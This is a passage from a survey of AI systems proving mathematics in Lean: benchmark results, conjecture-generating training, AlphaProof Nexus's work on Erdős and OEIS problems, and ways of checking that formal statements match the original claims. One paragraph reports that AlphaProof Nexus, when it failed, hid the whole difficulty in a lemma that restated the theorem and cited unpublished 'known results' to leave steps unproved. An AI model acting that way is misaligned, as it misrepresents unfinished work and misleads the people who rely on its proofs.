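General models can also work in proof assistants other than Lean. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proved ten of the twelve problems in Rocq. Researchers have trained far fewer models for Rocq than for Lean.

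### Lean-IMO-Bench

The older benchmarks no longer separate the best systems, so Kung and colleagues made Lean-IMO-Bench, which has 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. They used the basic set to compare revisions with independent attempts. The hardest advanced problems are about as hard as the hardest IMO problems.

| System | Basic | Advanced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 128 attempts | 10.0% | 0% |
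| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Hilbert | 36.6% | 6.6% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| Aristotle | 76.7% | 20.0% |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| LEAP | 83.3% | 56.7% |

LEAP solved every algebra and number theory problem in both sets. It solved all eight basic combinatorics problems but only two of the eight advanced ones. In geometry, for which Lean still has little support, it solved one of six basic problems and one of eight advanced ones, and no other system did better.

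Gemini's main difficulty was writing a long Lean proof without mistakes. Kung and colleagues gave it a correct proof of each problem in ordinary language and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. After 128 attempts, it still scored 20.0% and 3.3%.

Most of LEAP's improvement on the basic set came before the model could share lemmas. Revising its proofs took Gemini from 6 solved problems to 11. Dividing problems into lemmas raised the total to 22, and sharing the lemmas raised it to 25. Sharing helped more on the advanced set, where it raised the total from 12 to 17. Four of the five extra problems were in algebra and number theory. Some of these gains may be luck, since each version had only two runs. The later versions may also have used more computation.

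In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method than LEAP's, having Gemini 3.1 Pro revise a single proof up to 32 times without dividing it into lemmas. The model solved 16 or 17 basic problems and seven or eight advanced ones. Better search of Mathlib raised the best results to 21 basic and 12 advanced problems, about the same as LEAP without sharing. Their search method finds theorems that resemble the query, then follows links from each one to the results it depends on, which may be what the proof needs even if they share little wording with the query.

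LEAP's lead over Numina-Lean-Agent depends on the model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, LEAP solved twelve more basic problems than Numina-Lean-Agent. When both used Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini as an adviser, LEAP solved 27 and Numina-Lean-Agent solved 23. A fixed procedure may therefore help less when the model is better at managing its own work, though LEAP's figure with Opus comes from a single brief test.

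### General models and specialized provers

A specialized prover can still write better Lean than a general model when neither gets feedback. In *ProofEvolve*, Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave several models 16 attempts at each problem in part of PutnamBench. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 12.8%, GPT-5.5 solved 10.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved none. When they put Opus 4.8 into their own version of LEAP, it solved 64.7%.

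They also ran Hilbert with Opus 4.8 and a matching budget. This is a fairer test of the two procedures than the original results, and LEAP's lead was much smaller:

| Benchmark | Hilbert | LEAP | ProofEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PutnamBench (part) | 55.5% | 64.7% | 71.2% |
| 60 olympiad problems | 33.3% | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| CombiBench (combinatorics) | 49.0% | 50.0% | 49.0% |

The 60 olympiad problems come from the same source as Lean-IMO-Bench, on which Kung and colleagues had reported 70% for LEAP overall and about 22% for Hilbert. Differences in budget may explain much of the change. For example, according to *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), Logical Intelligence's Aleph solved 500 PutnamBench problems with a limit of $100 per problem and 668 with a limit of $1,400. Ye and colleagues also tested their system against their own rebuilt versions of its rivals.

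General models are easier to upgrade because a developer can switch to a newer one without retraining a prover. Specialized provers are smaller and cheaper, so they remain useful for routine lemmas, as in Hilbert. Training a prover can also still produce strong results, as when Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven of the 2025 Putnam problems. Kung and colleagues think combining a general planner with a specialized prover for individual steps could be very effective, but they did not test this.

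### Choosing plans and reusing lemmas

LEAP's depth-first search can spend a long time on an expensive plan before trying a cheaper one. *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) first estimates the cost of each open lemma. The cost of a plan is the sum over its lemmas, and the cost of a goal is the cost of its cheapest plan. If three lemmas are estimated to cost $0.10 each, for a total of $0.30, and a fresh attempt at the goal is estimated to cost $0.20, the program rejects the plan and requests another. A lemma that merely restates the goal does not lower the estimated cost.

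With a limit of $3 per problem, LEVER solved 77 of 80 PutnamBench problems at an average cost of $0.95. An agent that used the same model but kept the whole proof in one conversation solved 64 at an average of $1.44. LEVER's model wrote more text but processed less than half as much input, because each lemma had its own short conversation. The comparison may favour LEVER somewhat, since Jain and colleagues chose problems that had been fairly expensive for an earlier run of the other agent.

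LEAP also keeps its lemmas only while it works on one theorem. ProofEvolve saves its lemmas for later problems, after rewriting each one to state all the assumptions its proof used. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues gave a model relevant examples from a library of 5,546 proofs it had written earlier. Its success rate on 744 new theorems rose from 49.5% to 53.4%. Random examples from the same library gave 49.6%, so the gain depended on choosing relevant proofs.

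LEAP has also formalized part of a recent research result. Donald Knuth had asked whether the edges of a certain directed graph can be divided into three cycles that each visit every point. One step of the solution shows that a path following a certain rule on an m × m grid visits all m² squares before returning to the start. LEAP turned the argument, which takes about 20 pages in ordinary language, into more than 5,000 lines of Lean. It also solved nine Erdős problems from their formal statements alone, all of which another system, AlphaProof Nexus, had already solved.

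## STP and AlphaProof Nexus: writing new statements and settling open ones

In most of the systems above, people supplied the theorem and the model supplied the proof. STP (Self-play Theorem Prover), from 2025, also writes new statements and uses them to train itself. AlphaProof Nexus, from May 2026, works on existing open problems, statements that nobody knew to be true or false.

### One model in two roles

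In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) try to fix a weakness of expert iteration, the method used for GPT-f, in which a model retrains on its own accepted proofs. The model soon proves the easy statements in its training collection. After that, nearly all its attempts at the others fail, and it learns nothing from the failures. At one point in Dong and Ma's experiments, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the remaining statements were correct.

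STP's model therefore writes conjectures as well as proofs. Given a known theorem, its proof and a lemma that the proof uses, it produces a new, related conjecture. It first learns to do this from existing libraries. If two theorems in the same file use the same lemma, the earlier theorem serves as the input and the later one as the correct output.

The main training then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes conjectures based on theorems it has already proved. The program keeps no more of them than there are unproved statements in the original collection.
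2. The model makes 32 attempts to prove each conjecture and each unproved statement.
3. Lean checks the attempts, and the model trains on the correct proofs.
4. The model also trains on writing the conjectures that it could barely prove, meaning that between one and eight of the 32 attempts succeeded.

As the model gets better at proving, it proves conjectures of the earlier difficulty too often for them to count, so it has to write harder ones. False conjectures never count because no proof attempt can succeed.

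A conjecture can have a low success rate and still be bad, so STP has other filters. The proof must use the lemma that the model received, which keeps the conjecture close to its source. The program also divides the length of the shortest proof by the length of the statement and discards the fifth of conjectures with the lowest ratios. This removes long, complicated statements with trivial proofs.

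In early experiments, the model drifted towards algebraic manipulation even when it started from number theory. Dong and Ma therefore gave more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements, and let no lemma appear in more than a tenth of the inputs. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) still lists narrow topics and unstable training among STP's weaknesses.

### Results with and without conjectures

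After 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 automatically translated problems. The best earlier result from expert iteration was about 13%. Many of the remaining problems cannot be proved. Dong and Ma examined 20 of them by hand and found that 13 were unprovable, often because the original problem had left out an assumption.

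The two percentages come from different models. Dong and Ma made a fairer comparison in Isabelle. They took STP's model at two stages of training and continued from each with expert iteration alone, using the same number of attempted proofs. STP proved more from both starting points, probably because its model proved at least 47% of its own conjectures and so had far more correct proofs to learn from.

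Including the conjectures in a final round of training also raised scores on miniF2F and a college-level benchmark by two or three percentage points. STP reached 65.0% on miniF2F with 3,200 attempts, a score later provers have far surpassed.

### Provable is easier to score than interesting

Some of STP's conjectures are sensible exercises. From the fact that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, it produced the generalization

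(1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ

for every positive integer n. Another conjecture states that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1. The remainder is always 0, so this is true but pointless. Dong and Ma call it "somewhat unusual" and suggest that it may still help the model connect algebra with number theory.

A third example assumes that a, b and c are positive numbers with a sum of 1 and claims, among other things, that

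a/a² + b/b² + c/c² ≥ 3/4

The left side is 1/a + 1/b + 1/c, which is never less than 9. No mathematician would state the bound this way.

The number of a model's attempted proofs that Lean accepts measures how hard a conjecture is for that model. It does not distinguish a statement that is hard because it contains a new idea from one that is hard because it is clumsy. Whether a theorem is interesting depends on what else it explains and on what mathematicians already want to know, neither of which Lean can check. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) treats interest as something for a program to learn. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) addresses the narrower question of when self-play training can enlarge the set of theorems a system can prove.

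For training, dull conjectures may be good enough. For research, it is safer to start with questions that people have already found worth asking.

### Four agents for open problems

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, did this on a large scale at Google DeepMind. Their framework, AlphaProof Nexus, takes a Lean file in which the placeholder `sorry` stands in for the theorem's proof. Markers in the file show which parts the agent may edit. For a yes-or-no question, the agent may also edit the answer, so it can choose "true" or "false" and prove its choice.

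The team compared four agents, all built on Gemini 3.1 Pro:

- The basic agent edits the file, reads Lean's errors and edits again. When a session ends without a proof, the model leaves notes in the file for the next session. Several copies can run at once, but they share nothing.
- A version with AlphaProof can also send it unproved steps. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure.
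- An evolutionary version has copies that share their unfinished proofs and build on one another's work.
- The full agent combines AlphaProof with the evolutionary search.

An evolutionary search needs to know which unfinished proofs are promising, but Lean only reports whether a proof is complete. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks the sketches in groups of seven, and the program turns the rankings into ratings like those of chess players. To choose a sketch for further work, it computes

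score = q + 0.2 · √V / (v + 1)

where q is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is how often the program has chosen this sketch, and V is the total number of choices so far. When V is 100, an untried sketch gets a bonus of 2, while one that the program has chosen nine times gets 0.2.

### Nine Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and a website run by Thomas Bloom lists more than 1,200 posed by him and his collaborators. In February 2026, *Formal Conjectures* contained Lean versions of 353 of these problems. The team ran the full agent on all 353 and stopped after 3,000 sessions if it had found no proof. The agent settled nine, or 2.5%. DeepMind's experts then checked that each Lean statement matched the original question.

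One of the proofs is short enough to give in full. Suppose that every number from 1 to N is either red or blue. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N for which every such colouring contains k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. For example, W(3) is 9. A variant of Problem 138 asks whether the difference W(k + 1) − W(k) grows without limit. The agent proved that it does, because

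W(k + 1) ≥ W(k) + k

The proof starts with a colouring of the numbers below W(k) in which no k equally spaced numbers share a colour. It then colours the next k numbers one by one. Each becomes red unless that would complete k + 1 equally spaced red numbers, in which case it becomes blue.

This can fail only if some number n would complete a red sequence with spacing r and also a blue one with spacing b. The k earlier terms of each sequence must include a newly coloured number, so r and b are both less than k. The number n − br is then in both sequences, b steps before n in the red one and r steps before n in the blue one, but it can't be both colours. The colouring therefore extends to all k new numbers.

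The inequality settles the question, although it is weak. For W(4), it gives a lower bound of only 12, while the true value is 35.

The total of nine counts formal statements, which belong to seven numbered problems. Two are variants of the main problem, and one of these was not Erdős's own question. Two others ask about sets of integers in which no element divides the sum of two larger ones, and the answer to one implies the answer to the other. Erdős and Sárközy posed both in 1970, and several mathematicians had made partial progress. After DeepMind released the proofs, readers noticed that a small change to a construction in the original paper would have been enough to settle them. An internal OpenAI model independently found the result for Problem 846, which also follows from an argument that mathematicians had already published.

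This suggests that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them, though it doesn't make the proofs less correct.

When the agent failed, it often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem, as LEAP did on Putnam Problem A5. Instructions in the prompt didn't prevent this. It also left lemmas unproved by calling them known results, although nobody had published them.

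### The basic agent and the cost

The full agent solved Erdős problems at an average cost of a few hundred dollars each. This figure excludes the other 344 attempts, so finding nine solvable problems cost much more.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the simpler agents on the nine problems that the full agent had solved. The basic agent solved all nine, given 100 attempts at each. The team published a detailed cost comparison for six of the problems. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the agents without evolutionary search on Problems 125 and 138, but about twice as expensive on the other four. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

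The quality of the language model therefore mattered more than the system built around it. The team had chosen the full agent because simple loops using earlier models had done poorly on competition problems. The team never ran the basic agent on the other 344 problems, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the 353 it would have solved.

The problems were already known to be solvable when Kung and colleagues had LEAP prove the same nine theorems, so that result is evidence about LEAP's method and adds no new mathematics. *h1* (2026) describes another prover, which solved five of the six problems in the cost comparison. All its attempts on Problem 125 reached Lean's time limit.

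Older problems with known solutions are much cheaper. *Eureka* (2026), a public proving service that uses an open-weight model, reports token charges of $0.17 per PutnamBench problem.

### Conjectures about integer sequences

The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) records known and conjectured properties of a huge number of sequences. For this test, Gemini chose 500 that seemed interesting, not too famous and suitable for a prover from 2,649 open conjectures, and a Gemini-based agent translated them into Lean. Eight were dropped because of a change in Lean, which left 492.

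To guard against wrong definitions, the agent first had to prove that each formal sequence began with the right numbers. It then proved 44 conjectures that people judged to be correctly translated and previously unproved. DeepMind has released 38 of these proofs, according to *OEIS Open* (2026).

*OEIS Open* turned the 492 statements into a benchmark for general-purpose models. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30%, GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash settled 22%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus. DeepMind's team estimated that it had spent about $10 per settled conjecture, and up to about $50 for the hardest few. A post about the benchmark, *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, reports that 160 conjectures were settled across all the experiments.

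The newer models probably account for much of the improvement. The two counts may also differ because the benchmark accepts a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation, whereas DeepMind counted only results that passed its own review.

### Working with mathematicians

The full agent also worked on problems that researchers brought to it. One was to show that an optimization algorithm converges at a certain rate. The agent could edit the algorithm's step sizes, and it found new ones along with the proof. In another, it proved a conjecture about graphs that a computer program, Graffiti, had proposed 30 years earlier, in 1996.

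Problem 57 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green is whether two classes of functions are the same. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical calculations then suggested a counterexample. The researchers stated in Lean that this counterexample works, and the agent proved it.

According to Aarhus University, its mathematician Gergely Bérczi identified suitable problems for the project, validated solutions and helped write the proofs in ordinary language.

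### Starting from an informal proof

AlphaProof Nexus searches for proofs in Lean from the start. Its successes are mostly in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, which Mathlib covers well. Other systems find or receive a proof in ordinary language and formalize it afterwards. This lets the search draw on the whole literature, but somebody has to repair any gaps in the proof while formalizing it.

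*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied only the translation of existing proofs into Lean. The system proved all seven target theorems from two recent papers related to four Erdős problems, along with the lemmas they needed, for a total of 258 results over three runs. People had chosen the papers and the target theorems. The original proof for one of the problems, Problem 1196, came from people experimenting with GPT-5.4. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours.

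Formalizing a whole paper is hard partly because changing one definition can break distant proofs, and a repair can change the theorem without anyone noticing. LeanMarathon keeps the plan in a single Lean file and divides the work among four kinds of agent. The first writes the lemmas without proofs. The second compares the target theorems with the intended statements, and proving starts only after this check passes. Workers then prove separate lemmas in parallel, and a fourth agent repairs faults that affect several lemmas. Each lemma also has a proof in ordinary language, and the program rejects a change if the results cited in that proof differ from those the Lean code uses.

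In April 2026, Ju and colleagues presented a pipeline that covers both stages. One agent, Rethlas, writes a proof in ordinary language, and a second, Archon, formalizes it in Lean. Together they settled a question in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson had posed in 2014. Rethlas searched a database of 13.6 million mathematical statements and found a theorem by Jensen that was crucial to the proof. Archon had to fill gaps in Rethlas's argument and in the published sources before the proof could be verified in Lean. The team reports "essentially no human involvement" between the question and the verified proof.

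Archon formalized two other research results, one by itself and one after a one-sentence hint. In a separate number theory study, mathematicians proposed several possible theorems. Rethlas proved the conjectures, found that one assumption was unnecessary, and constructed a counterexample showing why another was needed. The study did not include a formal check of these results.

### Aristotle's proofs and Nathanson's new ones

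In the next case, the Lean proof came first, and a mathematician then wrote a new proof for people to read. In *Positivity and Negativity for h-Bases for n*, van Doorn, Monticone and Nathanson (2026) consider a version of the postage stamp problem. They choose three integers, form every sum of exactly h of them, with repetition allowed, and ask how far the sums can run from 0 without a gap.

If none of the three integers is negative, the largest possible end point is (h² + 6h + 1)/4, rounded down. Nathanson asked what happens if at least one is negative. For h = 2, the integers 0, 1 and 3 give the sums 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so the run ends at 4. The integers −1, 1 and 2 give −2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the run also ends at 4.

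Van Doorn and Monticone, who works at Harmonic, gave the question to Aristotle. Aristotle proved in Lean that sets with a negative integer do worse for every odd h and for h = 4, and do equally well for every other even h. Nathanson studied these arguments, asked Aristotle to clarify them, and developed new proofs that use some of its methods.

His version explains the difference between odd and even h. Let y be the difference between the largest and smallest of the three integers. If the run gets past h, it can't go beyond

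(h² + 6h + 1)/4 − (y − (h + 3)/2)²

For odd h, the maximum can therefore be reached only when y = (h + 3)/2. If one of the integers is negative, h would then have to divide a smaller positive integer, which is impossible.

Lean had already checked Aristotle's proofs, so the result did not depend on Nathanson's. Nathanson's proofs let readers follow the argument in a few pages. The three authors plan to build on the work to find the exact maximum when negative integers are allowed.

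### What people did in each case

When these papers call a result autonomous, they mean that no person helped to find the proof. People did different amounts of the remaining work:

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who wrote the formal statement | What people did afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STP | the model, starting from known theorems | the model | picked out examples to publish |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | contributors to *Formal Conjectures* | the same contributors | checked the statements, wrote readable proofs |
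| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS | Gemini, from conjectures in the encyclopedia | a Gemini-based agent | checked the translation and whether the result was new |
| Green's Problem 57 | researchers, from Green's list | researchers | asked Green what he had meant, then posed a corrected question |
| LeanMarathon | researchers, who also supplied the proofs | an agent, from targets that people had fixed | compared the system with Aristotle |
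| Anderson's question | researchers | Archon | explained the proof and its sources |
| Postage stamp problem | Nathanson | not stated | found new proofs |

Mathematicians who worked with AlphaProof Nexus told its developers that failed proof attempts had improved their understanding of a problem.

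## OpenAI's 2026 release of papers: does the formal statement match the claim?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers that an unreleased model had written about 372 open problems. In the announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it was including Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%.

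OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for new research. OpenAI had warned that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, so a reader might conclude that the papers with Lean code can be trusted.

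In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard cautions against assuming that the Lean code released with a paper proves its main theorem. About 290 of the theorems in OpenAI's release came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

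One of the 38 concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open in commutative algebra since 1960. The conjecture is about local rings, which describe a space near a single point. A ring's multiplicity is a whole number that measures how irregular the space is there, and the conjecture is that certain extensions of a ring never have a smaller multiplicity than the ring itself. The paper claims to prove this in full generality, but the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, so the full conjecture still depends on the written proof. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement in itself, but he suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete.

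Buzzard's figures don't quite fit together. He also writes that around 45% of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code, and he doesn't explain why this differs from 290. The 290 counts theorems rather than papers, and the release has almost two papers per problem, so several papers may share one formal theorem. Adding the 38 to the 290 gives 328, which is 45% of the papers, but Buzzard's wording includes the 38 in the 290. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof four days after the release.

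They wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November Buzzard reported that nobody had yet done this systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) independently compiled 96 of the Lean projects to measure the structure of the proofs. He reported no comparison of the formal statements with the papers.

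### Why Lean cannot detect a mismatch

Lean's kernel checks a proof against the formal statement and never receives the English claim. A program could compare the two only if someone first translated the English into a formal language, and that translation could contain the same mistake as the formal statement. At some point, a person or a language model has to judge whether the English and the formal statement mean the same thing.

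Buzzard gives a faulty attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which amounts to this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The formal statement looks right but is false, because the natural numbers in Lean include 0. Taking a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 gives a counterexample, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the code because it only defines a statement, and a false statement can be well formed. Requiring a, b and c to be positive corrects the statement.

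This mistake would come to light as soon as somebody tried to prove the statement, because a false statement has no correct proof. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives examples of both kinds, using the theorem that a continuous function f on a compact set K attains its maximum. The correct version assumes that K has at least one element and concludes:

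∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

In words, K contains a point x where f is at least as large as at every other point. If the translator forgets to assume that K has an element, the statement is false, because the empty set contains no such point. If the translator instead reverses the order of "there is" and "for all", the conclusion becomes:

∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

Now x may depend on y, so one can take x = y. The statement is then true of every function, continuous or not, and has a one-line proof. Lean would accept that proof, and a careless reader might mistake it for a proof of the original theorem. In a pilot study for the same paper, 19% of the formalizations that a leading system produced from graduate-level analysis changed the meaning.

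### Short statements that depend on long definitions

Some of OpenAI's formal statements are easy to check. The best-known paper in the release proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Experts have already reviewed that definition, so the reader only has to understand the nine lines.

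Mathlib lacks such definitions for many research topics. In November 2026, a contributor to *Formal Conjectures* proposed a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem about the geometry of spaces defined by polynomial equations. According to Buzzard, the statement alone relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code. Mathlib lacked several of the concepts it needed, including the cycle class map, which connects the subspaces of such a space with its topology.

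The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The formal statement is a few lines long, but its file imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. Around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

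He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. If a typing error had turned the definition of one sporadic group into that of some other group, the list would be missing a simple group. The theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false and have no proof. This argument doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, because letting in extra groups would leave the theorem true and might make it much easier to prove.

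A program can at least find the definitions a reader needs to check. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) starts from a theorem and follows its links to other parts of the project. It ignores anything that appears only in a theorem's proof, because the kernel checks proofs and a lemma used there can't change what the theorem means. It keeps everything in the statement and everything those definitions depend on. In a project on Brownian motion, this reduced the items behind the main theorem from 227 to 14.

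On average, the method reduced the number of items to read by 94% to 99% in three projects that consist mostly of proofs, but by only 27% in a cryptography project that consists mostly of definitions. These percentages don't measure reading time. The method assumes Mathlib's definitions are correct, and an expert still has to understand every definition that remains.

### Reading the statement

The most direct way to test whether a formal statement matches the original is to have experts read it, and they often find errors. *Euclean* (2026) describes a system that translates geometry problems into Lean using DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024. For 98.5% of 780 competition problems, the system produced at least one statement that Lean accepted. Graduate students experienced in Lean then read five accepted translations each for 180 of the harder problems. The first translation was correct for 48.9%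 of these problems, and at least one of the five was correct for 73.3%. Among the most difficult problems, the first translation was correct for only a fifth.

The share of translations that Lean accepts can fall when the translations get better. In one stage of *Euclean*, the model sketches a proof before translating, to bring out assumptions the text leaves out, such as the order of points on a line. In a test on 30 problems, adding this stage lowered the share of accepted translations from 52.1% to 50.0%. But readers who compared the results judged the version with the sketch better on seven problems and worse on three. Stating the extra assumptions gave the model more chances to make a mistake in Lean, while omitting them would have caused no error.

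Readers also disagree with one another. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had three people independently review translations of textbook statements. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the cases. One disagreement was over a statement about the map x ↦ (x, 1) between groups. The Lean translation did not explicitly say that the map is a homomorphism, meaning that it respects multiplication, because Mathlib's definition of the map already includes that property. Two reviewers rejected the translation because of this omission, and one accepted it.

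Expert reading is too slow for large collections, and a second reader doesn't catch everything, as the 28 errors in PutnamBench showed. Translating the Lean statement back into English is faster, but this test fails when the English doesn't show the mistake. A natural English version of Buzzard's faulty code is "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". To a reader who starts the natural numbers at 1, this is Fermat's Last Theorem. Yanahama and Sannai also point out that Lean treats 3/2 as a division of natural numbers, which gives 1, unless the code specifies another type. A back-translation that copies "3/2" would not reveal this.

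### Language models as judges

A model can also compare the English and the Lean directly. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 227 statements from university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra. They counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it and both judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave it at least nine points out of ten. Their translation system, which lets GPT-5.2 search for definitions and read Lean's errors, produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%.

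| Translator | Judged faithful |
| --- | --- |
| Models trained to write Lean proofs | 4.6–6.2% |
| Models trained to translate statements | 10.1–13.8% |
| General models, one attempt | 19.8–27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with search and Lean's feedback | 57.7% |

The models trained to write proofs did badly partly because they often tried to prove the theorem instead of stating it. Lean's error messages helped the last system most, but the judges rejected nearly half of the extra translations that became valid this way. A model that keeps changing a statement until Lean accepts it may end up with a different theorem.

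Zhang and colleagues compared the judges with human reviewers on 59 translations by Aristotle. The judges' verdicts matched the human majority on 54 (91.5%). Reviewers confirmed 44 of the judges' 46 acceptances but only 10 of their 13 rejections. Human reviewers also checked all 67 rejected translations by the team's own system and found 13 to be correct. One of the judges' mistakes was on the statement that every contractible space is connected and has trivial homotopy groups. Everyone who scored the translation accepted it, but Gemini gave it five points.

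Newer models translate much better. With GPT-5.2 as the only judge, it accepted 83% of first attempts from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own. A closer review of 54 rejected translations from the two newer models found only four real errors, so an older judge can make a strong translator look worse than it is. That review relied on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Opus had written some of the translations. The review also covered only rejected translations, so it would not have found errors the judge missed.

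Having a second model judge whether a translation is faithful helps less than it seems to. Gemini also accepted almost 99% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and Zhang and colleagues warn that different models tend to make the same mistakes. The textbook statements in their study also rely mostly on standard concepts. For research papers, a judge has to check new definitions as well. *MathAtlas* (2026) notes that earlier studies of faithfulness did not test this, and provides 200 labelled statements and definitions from graduate-level texts to test it.

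With more precise instructions, a model may catch some errors that an overall grade hides. *AIProver* (2026) prompts the model to go through the English statement one clause at a time and find the part of the Lean statement that expresses each object, hypothesis, quantifier and conclusion. The model then looks for anything in the Lean that is not in the English, such as an extra hypothesis. *FaithSieve* (2026), which checks formal versions of individual proof steps, has the model grade several aspects separately. A translation fails if it states the converse of the original or assumes what it should prove, regardless of its other grades.

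### Proving that two versions are equivalent

If a statement already has a trusted formal version, a prover can try to derive the new version from it, and vice versa. AlphaProof did this to select training data for its translator.

Zhang and colleagues had no official Lean versions of their textbook statements, so they used 40 translations that an expert had approved. They paired these with other translations of the same statements that the model judges had accepted, which gave 183 pairs. For each pair, they searched for proofs that each version implies the other, first with a Lean search tactic and then with a small language model. They found proofs in both directions for 113 pairs, including 67 in which the two versions were written quite differently. The other 70 pairs may also be equivalent, since the search was limited and failing to find a proof doesn't show that the versions differ.

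Theorems already known to be true pose a further difficulty, because in ordinary logic any two true statements imply each other. For example, one can "derive" the infinity of the primes from Fermat's Last Theorem by ignoring Fermat's theorem and giving Euclid's proof. The test therefore requires each derivation to use the statement it starts from, which makes such empty derivations less likely. Even a genuine equivalence shows only that the new version is as good as the trusted one, so if the trusted version omits a hypothesis, the new version has the same fault.

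### Trying to refute the statement

The last kind of test looks for counterexamples. If the original theorem is true and Lean confirms that the translation is false, the translation must be wrong, so the test doesn't depend on a reader's judgement. MechGeo found 14 faulty translations of olympiad problems this way. *Euclean* ran Aristotle on 100 randomly chosen translations of geometry problems and excluded 56 because Aristotle refuted them, they had other concrete counterexamples, or an obvious error had made them trivial. Aristotle proved 25 of the remaining 44 and could neither prove nor refute the other 19.

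More than half of the random sample was visibly wrong, although Lean had accepted every statement. The 25 proved statements may still be mistranslations, because a statement that is too weak can also have a proof. The 19 unresolved ones may be hard problems or false statements whose counterexamples Aristotle missed.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, applied automatic checks to five well-known benchmarks, including miniF2F. With copies and revised editions, these came to 13 collections with about 10,000 problems. One check looks for numbers that make a theorem false, and another for hypotheses that contradict each other. Others look for operations that Lean defines in unexpected ways, such as division by zero, which gives 0. If a formula contains a division, the program tries to prove from the hypotheses that the divisor is not zero, and warns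 if it can't.

The program reported 4,833 possible faults. Lean confirmed 398 of them, mostly false theorems and contradictory hypotheses. These numbers are not an error rate for the benchmarks, because the same problem can appear in several collections and many warnings are harmless. For example, the program may issue a warning even when a variable's type already guarantees that it is positive.

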